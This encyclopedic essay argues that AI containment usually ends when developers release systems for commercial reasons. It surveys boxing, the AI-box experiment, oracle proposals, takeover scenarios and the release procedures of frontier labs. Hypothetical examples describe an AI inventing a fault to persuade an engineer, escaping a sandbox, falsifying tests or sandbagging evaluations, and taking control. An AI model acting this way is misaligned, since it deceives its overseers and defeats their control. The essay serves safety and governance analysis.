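# Voluntary release under commercial pressure as the usual way AI containment ends

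## What containment is and the four ways it can end

AI containment means keeping an AI system in an environment that limits what the system can reach and who can use it. Older texts call this "boxing" or "confinement". Developers contain a new system mainly to test what it can do before it has customers, an internet connection or any other means of doing harm. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) use the three terms interchangeably. They describe containment as a set of barriers for the testing period and accept that it is not a long-term solution to AI safety.

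Other writers define these terms differently. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2016) uses "confinement" only for measures inside the AI system, and "containment" also for measures in the rest of the world, such as enforcement. The wider sense is more useful for a commercial system, because a company's decision about who may hold an account limits the system's effects just as a locked-down machine does.

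The gatekeeper is the person or organization with the power to loosen or end containment. The usual technical means of containment is a sandbox, a restricted computing environment in which a program runs without free access to other systems. Sandboxes matter most for agents, which are AI systems that use tools, such as a browser or a command line, to take a series of actions toward a goal.

### Degrees of containment

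How contained a system is depends on at least four things: who may use it, what tools it has, which networks it can reach, and whether the gatekeeper can withdraw access later.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sets out six levels of user access: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through the cloud or an API (a channel through which other people's software sends requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. The step from API to download matters most for control. While the model stays on the developer's own machines, the developer can watch how people use it and cut them off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises this arrangement, which is usually called structured access. Publishing the weights (the numerical parameters produced by training) ends this control, because anyone can then run the model and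 nobody can recall it. Users can also modify the model without restriction, as the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes, so they can remove its safeguards.

Solaiman's levels rank people's access to a model, but the model's own access to everything else can vary just as widely. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists requirements for a container that holds an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with human-level ability across most tasks). The container should block unintended channels in and out, "most obviously" the internet. It should also keep the system from tampering with its own logs, run checks that shut the system down when something looks wrong, make each run repeatable, allow a clean reset of the hardware, and stop parallel experiments from communicating. Unplugging the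 network cable meets only some of these requirements, and Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may create new connections to get around technical problems.

Babcock and colleagues also sort containment mechanisms by how much they burden the developer. A light mechanism is about as much trouble as a software library, a medium one noticeably slows the system or its development, and a heavy one severely reduces the system's usefulness. An easily reached off-button is light. Restricting the system's output to a few multiple-choice answers is heavy. It would address the danger of the system talking its way out, but it would also make the system much harder to study and much less useful. Most of the measures that earlier authors had proposed were heavy, and Babcock and colleagues thought them too burdensome for any project with competitors.

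### Four routes out

Suppose a company called Larkfield has built an AI system that designs industrial enzymes. It keeps the system on isolated machines, where six engineers may ask it questions. Containment could end in any of these ways.

- Persuasion: the system tells an engineer that a fault will wipe out months of work unless she connects it to an outside server. The fault does not exist, but she believes the story and makes the connection.
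- Technical escape: the system finds a bug in the sandbox software and reaches the company's main network. Nobody has agreed to anything.
- Leak or theft: a contractor copies the weights to a drive and posts them on a file-sharing site.
- Voluntary release: a rival starts to sell a similar product, and Larkfield's directors decide to open the system to paying customers the following month.

Larkfield's directors act under commercial pressure. This pressure is the revenue, funding and market position that a developer loses by keeping a system contained, including whatever rivals gain in the meantime. Release can also be voluntary without such pressure, as it would be if a university laboratory published a model because its members believe in open science.

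Persuasion and voluntary release are the hardest to tell apart, because in both a gatekeeper opens the gate on purpose. They differ in what causes the decision. If Larkfield's directors would have opened the system to customers whatever it had told them, the release is voluntary, even if the system also argued eloquently for its own merits. If the decision depended on an argument or a deception that came from the system, it counts as persuasion. A system can deceive without saying anything. Babcock and colleagues expect that an unsafe AGI would have a motive to falsify its tests so that researchers think it safe. A company that relied on falsified tests to release a product would have commercial reasons for the release but would also have been deceived. Such a case counts as persuasion if honest test results would have stopped the release.

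A guard's formal authority matters less than who initiates the breach. A night cleaner with a telephone, for example, has no right to open anything but still has the power to do it. Containment ends by persuasion if the system talks the cleaner into helping, and by theft if the cleaner copies the weights on his own initiative.

### Two hard cases

Voluntary release can be partial. For example, a developer might add web search to a chatbot that millions of people already use but that can only exchange text with them. The developer has then, for its own reasons, given the system a tool and a network connection that it lacked before. This is a partial release even though the set of users is the same and the developer can switch the search off again.

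An AI that can only search and read the web can still send information out. To fetch a page, it sends a request to someone else's computer, and the address in that request can carry information. In 2002, when the matter was hypothetical, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, listed "input-only" internet access of this kind among the things that a real AI "could obviously use to get loose". The danger depends on what the system can do and which requests the developer allows, and with a weak model there may be almost none.

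Suppose a developer's own staff use an unreleased model as an agent to write and run code, with an open connection to the internet. The model is fully closed on Solaiman's scale because no customer has access to it. Containment still holds for users, but it has ended for tools and network because the developer chose to give the model access it did not have before. This too is voluntary release, although the word is an awkward fit for a model that has stayed inside the company. The commercial pressure is also less direct, since the developer gains faster work but no sales.

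The same model might later get past a filter meant to keep it off certain websites, which would be a technical escape following a voluntary release. One system's history can include several routes out of containment, so anyone counting them has to identify what access the system gained at each step and who, if anyone, allowed it.

### Where the persuasion picture came from

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that confinement was intrinsically impractical. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over a few years of their own time, he wrote, the prisoners would surely come up with helpful advice that happened to set them free. People repeatedly told Yudkowsky that a jailer could ignore such advice. They were sure that no words on a screen could make them open a box they had resolved to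 keep shut, and in 2002 he offered to test this.

In Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, one person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, and they talk by private text chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper does not let the AI out, the AI player pays him a small sum. The first two games had few rules beyond the minimum time and a promise of secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote the full protocol afterwards, though he says he had followed the AI player's rules from the start. Under that protocol, the AI player may lie but may not offer the gatekeeper anything real, such as money after the game. The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly, so tricking him into typing the words of release does not count. He may resist by arguing, being stubborn or dropping out of character, as long as he keeps talking. Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent.

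Nathan Russell played gatekeeper in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean did so in July with $20. Both let Yudkowsky out. People then began to offer him stakes in the thousands of dollars. He played three more games, won the first, lost the other two, and then stopped playing. The gatekeeper who lost the first of those games later wrote that he had planned to be indifferent to the money because he was curious about Yudkowsky's method. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious outside motive to win.

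Others have repeated the game. Justin Corwin ran 26 experiments with no time limit, and he approached his opponents himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. The entry on AI boxing at the forum LessWrong records that both men got out many times but not every time. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports one win in each role, and by the end of 2013 he put his record at three wins and three losses. In a later game, a software engineer who posts as Datawitch played the Gatekeeper, began certain of victory by their own account, and gave in after about four hours. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* lists three departures from the rules: the players staked no money, did not register the game in advance, and talked over Discord instead of the older chat service the rules name.

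Yudkowsky himself calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He has never published the texts because, he says, readers would only tell themselves that they would have resisted that particular argument. That worry is fair, but without the texts outsiders cannot check why any gatekeeper let the AI out. A gatekeeper might, for instance, have wanted the world to take AI risk more seriously. Surprising results are also probably more likely to be reported. One reader of Datawitch's post had won as gatekeeper and wondered how many other winners had, like him, not thought it worth reporting. And every gatekeeper knew that the "AI" was a human being who could do no damage if released.

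However, the AI players were ordinary people with an evening to spend, and a superhuman system would have more skill and far more time. A guard also has to succeed every time, so even a low rate of failure would be alarming. The games therefore cast some doubt on the claim that a forewarned person can be certain of holding out. They give no usable estimate of how often a real guard would fail, and the two losses at high stakes suggest that motive matters a good deal.

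The game differs most from an actual company in the gatekeeper's motive. Yudkowsky's protocol gives the gatekeeper sole power over the decision, and his task for the two hours is to refuse. The only real money involved is what he receives for refusing. Anything the AI offers in return for its freedom, even a cure for cancer, is fictional. Yudkowsky suggested several variants for others to try, including a committee of gatekeepers and a guard who can open the box but isn't authorized to, but none of them pays the gatekeeper for opening it. A participant in a later forum discussion pointed out that with a real AI, both the penalties for a wrong release and the rewards for letting it out would be real.

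### A sealed system and a system that only answers

The philosopher David Chalmers described those rewards in 2010, when he considered what he called a leakproof singularity. Researchers would build advanced AI inside a simulated world on a computer and let nothing out of it. Chalmers concluded that this was impossible, or at least pointless, because a useful or even interesting system must affect people in some way. People must at least observe it, and once they do, information has left the simulated world. He added that the creators would presumably be able to give the system more access, such as to the internet or physical machinery, and that many of the benefits of advanced AI might lie in that access.

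Chalmers then turned to persuasion. He thought a system far more intelligent than its makers could use human psychology to work out what to say to them, and would get out if it wanted to. But the earlier part of his argument requires only an owner who built the system for a purpose, even if the system has no such cunning or wish to leave. Chalmers still favoured simulated worlds for early systems. He imagined that researchers would watch these worlds and, if they liked what they saw, remove the barriers in stages, first allowing limited communication and later a connection to the physical world.

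In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a compromise they called an Oracle AI, which does nothing except answer questions. They judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. The owner gives up less by containing an oracle, because it may not need any outside contact to answer questions. Its output can be as narrow as a yes or a no. Bostrom later suggested building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only when all of them agree, as a partial guard against answers that manipulate the reader.

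Part of the danger is the one Vinge described, that somebody reads the system's answers and acts on them. The rest depends on whether the owner remains satisfied with answers alone. If Larkfield wants its enzymes made and tested as well as described, either its staff must carry out every step by hand or it must connect the system to laboratory equipment and suppliers. Some people who debated the box game expected companies to connect their systems almost at once.

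## The argument and who has made it

That expectation is one piece of a larger argument, which has four premises (1 to 4) and two conclusions (5 and 6):

1. Developers hold the power to end containment.
2. Containment costs them revenue.
3. Competition raises the cost of waiting, because rivals win customers and funding in the meantime.
4. Developers have repeatedly widened access to their systems, and no AI persuaded them to do it.
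5. Voluntary release is therefore the usual way containment ends.
6. People whose threat models (their accounts of how a harm could come about) centre on a persuaded guard are therefore looking in the wrong place.

The premises about power, revenue and competition would make release likely even if nobody had released anything yet. Larkfield's directors can open their enzyme system whenever they choose. They lose sales every month they keep it closed, and more once a rival is selling. The premise about past releases can't support a forecast without the others, since an industry may drop its early habits. The others aren't enough without it either, because fear of lawsuits or of a disaster might outweigh a good deal of lost revenue.

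The conclusion about threat models also assumes that people should guard most carefully against whatever happens most often, which isn't generally true. A bank may lose money to card fraud every day and to armed robbers once in twenty years, and it still has good reason to train its cashiers for a robbery. Someone could accept that developers release most systems and still worry mainly about persuasion, if she thought the few systems they kept back would be the most persuasive.

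### Three strengths of the claim

The word "usual" leaves room for claims of three different strengths:

- Release is common. Developers often widen access for their own reasons.
- Release is the most common route. Containment ends this way more often than by persuasion, technical escape, or leak and theft.
- Release will also be the route for dangerous systems. Developers will open the gate even for systems that really need containment.

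A list of product launches would show that release is common, but showing that it is the most common route would require counting exits of every kind. The result would depend on the counting rule, since a single chatbot can add a dozen releases if every new tool counts, but only one if the count is limited to each system's first exit. A count from public records will also overrepresent voluntary release, because companies advertise their launches but may keep quiet about an escape or a theft, and may never notice some of them.

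Past launches are weakest as evidence of what companies would do with dangerous systems, because in most cases the developer presumably believed its system was fairly harmless. A company that sells a chatbot it thinks harmless might not sell a system it thinks could help someone start an epidemic. Customers will pay more for a more capable system, but the company might also be held responsible for greater damage, so incentives alone don't determine whether it would release one. The best evidence would come from cases in which a developer judged its own system dangerous while rivals were catching up, and had to decide whether to release it.

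A developer may also release a dangerous system in the mistaken belief that it is safe. The release is still voluntary, so the claim about dangerous systems comes true even though nobody knowingly took a great risk. A forecast about such systems therefore depends partly on how well developers can recognize danger before release.

### Competition and confinement in Vinge's essay

Writers supplied the parts of the argument over more than thirty years, often while arguing for something else. In *The Singularity*, Vinge (1993) discussed both competition and confinement but only partly connected them. He thought people would keep working toward superhuman AI even if every government feared it, because each advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, "economic, military, even artistic". Laws against such advances, he argued, would only ensure that someone else got them first. This explains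 why people would build such systems but doesn't address what they would do with one they had contained.

Vinge discussed confinement in reply to Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, who believed that people could confine superhuman devices and still examine and use their results safely. Vinge's only argument against physical confinement was his fast-thinking prisoner. He raised competition only as an objection to rules built into the machine's mind, on the model of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He argued that any rules strict enough to work would leave the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

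The same reasoning applies to containment, though Vinge didn't apply it there. If containment makes a system less useful, a competitor with an uncontained system has the advantage.

### "Oracles are likely to be released"

Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, and Roman Yampolskiy applied the reasoning directly to containment in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI. They observed that an AGI free to act could serve its creators better than a constrained one, which makes it less likely that every developer will adopt constraints.

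Sotala and Yampolskiy developed the point in a passage headed "Oracles are likely to be released". It takes time for a person to read each of an oracle's answers and act on it. Trading algorithms already made decisions within fractions of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each one. Even investors with longer horizons gain from being quicker than their competitors. They expected financial firms to take up most advances toward general AI quickly, leaving people little opportunity to vet all the decisions.

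Sotala and Yampolskiy's other main example is military. The US armed forces wanted to move the operators of robotic weapons from "in the loop", where a person must order each potentially lethal action, to "on the loop", where the person supervises and can step in. With some missile-defence systems, the operator already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. They concluded that autonomous systems would come to dominate any broad field where the stakes are high, there are opponents and speed matters. A side whose opponents hand decisions to AI may have little choice but to do the same.

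In these examples, no machine persuades anyone to do anything. They fit a trading desk better than Larkfield, where a chemist can spend an afternoon reading an enzyme design and lose very little. Larkfield's directors feel the pressure through sales, and a rival's product matters much more to them than a rival's reaction time. The examples also concern the system's operator, which may not be the company that developed it.

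### Sotala's list of motives

A year later, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala treated voluntary release as a separate route to AI autonomy, alongside two others. In one, the AI escapes by manipulating people or exploiting security weaknesses. In the other, it stays contained but ends up effectively in control. Sotala pointed out that containment assumes the people who build an AI want to keep it contained. He listed four reasons why they might not, and added a fifth in 2018 in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*.

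- Profit or competition: a company may run better with a capable AI in charge, or with AI in place of all its employees. Once competitors hand their companies to AI, a firm that refuses is likely to fall behind.
- Ethics: the designer may think it wrong to confine a mind, or may come to see the AI as something like a child who deserves freedom.
- Confidence in safety: the researchers may believe that the system is too weak to be a threat, or that they have successfully given it human values. They may be right or wrong.
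- Desperation: someone who is dying or losing a war may free a dangerous AI because even a small chance of rescue beats near-certain death. Sotala took this case from the economist James Miller.
- Crime or terrorism: this is the motive he added in 2018.

Sotala expected commercial pressure to begin while AI systems were still narrow, meaning good at only a few tasks, and to grow as they became more general. He also noted that large, established firms should be careful, because an AI in charge of a company can do it great harm if it malfunctions. But this caution gives startups a reason to gamble, since they can use autonomy to overtake the firms that hold back. He thought that some companies would accept the risk if the profit were large enough, and gave automated trading as an example. Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012 through a software fault, and other firms still trusted such systems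 with enormous sums.

These motives are hard to separate in practice. Larkfield's directors might release their system both because a rival has overtaken them and because they believe it is safe, and they might not know which reason was decisive. A developer might also release a system because it is confident that the system is too weak to do harm. If the developer is right, the containment was unnecessary, and the release is poor evidence of what commercial pressure can make a developer do.

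Sotala added that one careful group achieves little by containing its own AI if another group later builds one and sets it free. On this view, the least cautious developer can endanger everyone by releasing its AI, even if most developers resist the pressure to do so. This differs from the claim that release is the usual way containment ends, because it could be true even if release were rare.

Sotala did not rank the routes either. His 2018 post describes a "classic takeover", in which an AI escapes its makers, and a "gradual takeover", in which companies, governments and individuals hand functions over to AI systems because it benefits them, until the systems make all the decisions. He wanted readers to see that any of several routes could end in disaster, and he warned against concentrating on a single scenario. That warning applies to voluntary release as well as persuasion. However,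 Sotala has also recalled writing comments, which he could no longer find, asking why anyone bothered with arguments about escape when financial incentives made release inevitable.

### Tegmark's broken rules

By the spring of 2023, writers could point to products that companies had already launched. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay for TIME magazine, Tegmark (2023) listed four precautions that he said were once conventional wisdom about powerful AI. Developers should not teach it to code, which would help it improve itself; connect it to the internet, where it could learn to manipulate people or gain power; give it a public API, which malicious users could build into their own programs; or start an arms race, which gives everyone a reason to put speed before safety.

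Tegmark wrote that the industry had broken all of these rules. He believed that the heads of the leading companies had good intentions, and he praised those who had voiced concern in public. But he thought the race made it hard for them to resist commercial and geopolitical pressure, and he concluded that "no player can pause alone."

Only the rules about the internet and the API concern containment directly. Teaching a system to code changes what it can do inside its container, and the arms race restates the competition premise. Tegmark also didn't name anyone who held these rules before the industry broke them, so the essay doesn't show that any developer ever accepted them.

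Tegmark suspected that money affects what experts allow themselves to believe. He quoted the novelist Upton Sinclair on how hard it is for a man to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. He applied the remark to AI researchers who overlook superintelligence, though he thought ordinary cognitive biases were also partly responsible. If he is right, confidence in a system's safety, which Sotala listed as a separate motive for release, can result from commercial pressure.

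### Why Yudkowsky and Soares treat persuasion as secondary

Yudkowsky did more than anyone to make famous the scenario in which an AI persuades its guard to release it, but he now gives that scenario a minor part. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) answer, "They won't." They recall that fifteen years earlier sceptics had told them nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. Companies now try as hard as they can to connect their AIs to the internet, they write, and let them run code under limits that regularly fail. They explain this by profit, since an AI that can read a customer's email and use the web earns more, and by rivalry, since a company that constrained its AI tightly would leave control of the future to a more reckless one. The page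 contains all the premises of the commercial argument, at least in outline.

They then argue that a box would fail even if a developer insisted on one. Suppose the AI may talk to only one person, Alice, and its owners hope to get miraculous new technology from it through her. Alice will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, because the purpose is to build what no human could build alone. The AI can then act in the world through her.

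Alice does not have to be gullible for this to happen. She can refuse every plea for release and still build the device the AI designed. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a sufficiently clever AI could probably manipulate even a paranoid gatekeeper, and they mention in a footnote one of Yudkowsky's wins in the AI-box experiment. But they complain that people often mistake this for their main point. They mainly argue that an AI with no effect on the world is safe but useless, and that any effect that makes it useful also gives it a way to do harm.

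This argument is weaker if Alice can check what she receives. Yampolskiy had proposed limiting a contained AI to "safe questions", which a person could in principle answer without it. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of a researcher who has two possible cures for cancer and asks which to pursue first. She could have found the better treatment herself in time, so the AI only speeds up her work. An AI restricted in this way has some use, and its owner does not have to carry out plans that nobody understands. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that people want superintelligence for feats no human can manage, so few owners would accept this limit. Their dilemma therefore applies most strongly to the most ambitious uses. An owner who gives up the revenue from those uses may be able to keep the AI in a box and use it for modest tasks.

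The story of Alice supports only part of the commercial argument. It gives a reason to consider scenarios other than an AI persuading its guard to release it, but it is no evidence that developers usually release their AIs voluntarily, because Alice's employers never do. It is closest to Sotala's case of an AI that remains contained but is effectively in control.

### Did dismissing boxing help to end it?

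In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which would let its model GPT-4 browse the web and use other companies' services. In *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the company's safety reasoning, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion that followed partly blamed AI safety advocates.

According to this commenter, Yudkowsky warned that AI would kill everyone, and technological optimists proposed putting it in a box. Yudkowsky explained, correctly in the commenter's view, why that wouldn't work. By the 2020s the optimists had accepted his point and no longer bothered with boxes, which dismayed the safety advocates. The commenter asked whether OpenAI would have been more reluctant to connect GPT to the internet if the advocates had pushed hard for boxing instead. Plugins and Microsoft's new Bing chatbot might have been delayed by a year or two, or indefinitely.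 The commenter admitted that nobody could know, but found it strange to complain that something hadn't happened when no one had ever said it needed to.

The same commenter had proposed their own containment plan. Developers would train a general AI on data with all information about humans and computers removed, keep it in a sandbox, and sell the digital goods it made, such as games and art, after checking them for hidden dangers. The commenter accepted that this would earn less than a model connected to the internet. Safety researchers had replied that the plan might buy a little time but would not contain a vastly superhuman AI. Another participant thought this kind of answer was the problem. They wrote that Yudkowsky rejected any procedure in which he could find a hole, even though an imperfect one might still have slowed things down or given more warning.

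The objection is compatible with the claim that developers release systems voluntarily, but it changes the explanation. If OpenAI connected its models partly because nobody had pressed it not to, then commercial pressure met little resistance, and the outcome is weaker evidence of how strong that pressure is. Advocates who did press developers might hold back later systems, including the dangerous ones.

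"No one" is too strong as a historical claim. In 2015 Sotala and Yampolskiy named confinement among the most promising proposals for the medium term. They called it a useful first line of defence and suggested that someone develop ready-made containment software, easy and cheap enough for a project with little interest in security. The following year, Babcock and colleagues were drawing up requirements for containers. In a similar forum discussion, another participant recalled broad agreement that a box could not hold a steadily improving AI for long, but no agreement that developers should do without one in the meantime. Still, the objection is about pressure on companies, and a recommendation in a physics journal puts very little pressure on them. However, a commenter who called the neglect of boxing the safety community's largest failure conceded that OpenAI and other companies would probably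 have resisted it.

The best evidence would be the developers' own records from when they decided to connect their models. If staff proposed keeping a model offline and managers refused because of cost or rivals, the advocates' silence made little difference. If nobody raised the idea, or if managers cited the argument that boxes don't work, the objection is much stronger. It would also help to compare companies whose staff followed the debates on LessWrong with companies whose staff had never heard of them. If both groups connected their models equally readily, the dismissal of boxing is very unlikely to be the reason.

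Developers' responses to requests for other burdensome precautions provide a further test. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, and Tegmark reported in April that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had agreed to it. This is some evidence against the idea that developers would have taken precautions if only someone had asked. But pausing training is different from keeping a finished model off the internet, and the campaign for a pause had only just begun, whereas safety advocates could have spent a decade arguing for containment.

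## Who has the power to release a system

The first premise of the commercial argument is that developers have the power to end containment. A company that keeps a model on its own machines can open it to customers. But the company's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards, can divide the power to release the model among people within the company. A law or a business partner may also take some of that power away.

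### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish safety frameworks, and OpenAI gives the most detail about who decides. Its rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was preparing a new version. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, still refers readers to the older document for the details of how it governs deployment. The procedure has five steps:

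1. OpenAI's staff run automated tests on the model before deployment and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. They try to measure the most that a determined attacker could get out of it, for instance by testing a version that almost never refuses a request.
2. For a model that reaches a threshold of dangerous capability, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways severe harm could come about, how well the planned safeguards work against each, and how much risk remains.
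3. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company, reads the reports. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk.
5. The Safety and Security Committee of the board of directors can demand information and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

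The advisory group has no veto. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for a year at a time and chooses its chair. Leadership can also decide without hearing from the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Outside organizations may test the model too, but only if OpenAI thinks the deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available.

The board has more power than the advisory group but acts later. Management does not need its consent to launch a model, so directors must learn of a decision and then object to it. At that point they can cut off customers who use the model through an API, but they cannot recall published weights. The board's committee has some distance from management. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its chief executive, Sam Altman, no longer sat on the committee and that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would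 chair it.

All of this applies only to what OpenAI calls severe harm, which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It also applies only to three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI deals with smaller harms elsewhere.

In November 2026, OpenAI described further gates in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The post divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review to advance to each stage. OpenAI therefore treats internal use as a release decision in its own right. The post is vaguer about who makes these decisions. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's committee, so it is unclear whether either step is required.

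It has also become less clear who does the testing. According to the summary of OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team, which had watched for catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. An AI system wrote the summary, so it is weak evidence about the details.

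### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff reported on a model's capabilities, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company could release it. Staff who thought the company was breaking the policy could tell that officer anonymously.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026 and now publishes Risk Reports. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the company uses these reports to explain why it continues to develop and deploy its models. It can also use them to announce that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed itself.

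Anthropic's management can't go ahead alone if it justifies the decision partly by how little risk the company's model adds to what other companies' models already pose. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. This check is stronger than the one at OpenAI, where the board may intervene but nobody has to ask it first. However, it applies only to this one justification, and management writes the report that shows which justification it relied on.

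Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. The tests check whether the model has reached a Critical Capability Level, a level of ability at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. If it has, staff add safeguards, assess the remaining risk and write a safety case, a structured argument that the deployment is acceptably safe. The release can go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk.

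Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does not identify who has the power to release a system. Its governance section is a single paragraph about clearly defined responsibilities and escalation procedures. Google (2026) names a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, and this is presumably the body with that power. It is unclear who sits on the forum or who can overrule it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on frontier AI risk, also calls the governance section thin and finds that the framework relies on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

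Google DeepMind also allows some access to its models outside this procedure. It may skip the capability assessment for low-risk deployments, such as to a small number of trusted testers, if the governance function agrees. For capabilities that people could misuse, such as help with a cyberattack, the company must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before external deployment, but its own staff may use the model earlier. For models that could automate AI research or evade oversight, high-risk internal use needs approval too.

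### How the company differs from the guard

Yudkowsky's game had a single gatekeeper, whereas a release at OpenAI passes through testers, an advisory group and a chief executive, all overseen by a board. It would seem much harder for an AI to talk its way past so many people.

But most of these people don't need to talk to the model. They read reports about it, so the model's best chance to influence them is to behave differently during testing. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and lists it among the risks it is still studying. It plans to find ways of testing that overcome the problem, or else to assume the worst about what the model can do. If sandbagging succeeded, adding committee members would help little, because they would all read the same misleading report.

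The clearest difference is that the player in the game earned money by keeping the AI in, whereas a developer earns subscriptions and fees by letting customers use it. Many employees who advise on the decision own shares whose value depends on those sales. The frameworks do not remove this financial interest. OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision and is also responsible for the company's revenue.

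A developer can also change its own framework, whereas the player could not rewrite the protocol during the game. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which goes through the usual process up to leadership. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also both allow themselves to consider rival models' safeguards. A company could therefore follow its framework and still release a system that an earlier version of the framework would have held back.

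Developers also weigh danger against other considerations. OpenAI's advisory group is supposed to recommend further measures that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Google DeepMind wants its safeguards to be proportionate, "thus balancing safety with innovation". A guard whose only job was to refuse, as in the game, would never release even a useful and harmless model, so the game is a poor guide to good judgement in this respect. But when developers weigh other considerations, a person who wants to hold a model back has to show that the danger outweighs them.

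A company also has some advantages over the guard. It can take months to decide, try the model on a few users first, and change its mind. It can also refuse to release a model, as OpenAI did in 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The Bing test in India

These procedures work only if people follow them. In late 2022, before any of the current frameworks existed, Microsoft tested an OpenAI model on the public without the review the two companies had agreed on.

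OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor and cloud provider, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which neither company had yet released. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, told the *New York Times* he had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from launching the new version more widely.

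Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied this and told the newspaper that the tests in India had used no OpenAI models. After the article appeared, he corrected himself, saying Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. He said the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them later.

Microsoft has conceded the central accusation, that people outside the two companies used an early GPT-4 before the board had reviewed it. Kokotajlo's claim that the board did nothing afterwards rests mainly on his word. It is also unclear why the board was bypassed. Commercial pressure is a natural explanation, since Microsoft badly wanted to challenge Google in search, but somebody may have thought the test was too small to need a review. The later approval suggests that the board might have allowed the test anyway.

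The journalist Keach Hagey later reported that one of OpenAI's directors learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting, and that Altman had not mentioned it. If so, the episode shows that directors can't use their power to reverse a decision if they don't know it has been made.

It also complicates the first premise, because OpenAI developed the model but Microsoft released it to users. Anyone with a working copy and a product to put it in had the power to release it, and an agreement between the companies was not enough to take that power away.

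### Who can refuse from outside

The European Commission has the strongest formal power. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, a category that includes the large chatbots. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

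The European Commission can stop a release, but in practice it will usually do so after the launch. A developer does not need a licence from the Commission, so it can release a model unless the Commission objects. An order to stop a release would also apply only in the EU. For now, OpenAI decides for itself whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee that work for EU purposes. The framework commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds enough safeguards.

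New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives the state no power to approve or refuse the launch of an AI model. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban. The amended law requires developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state can inspect developers and seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, works in much the same way.

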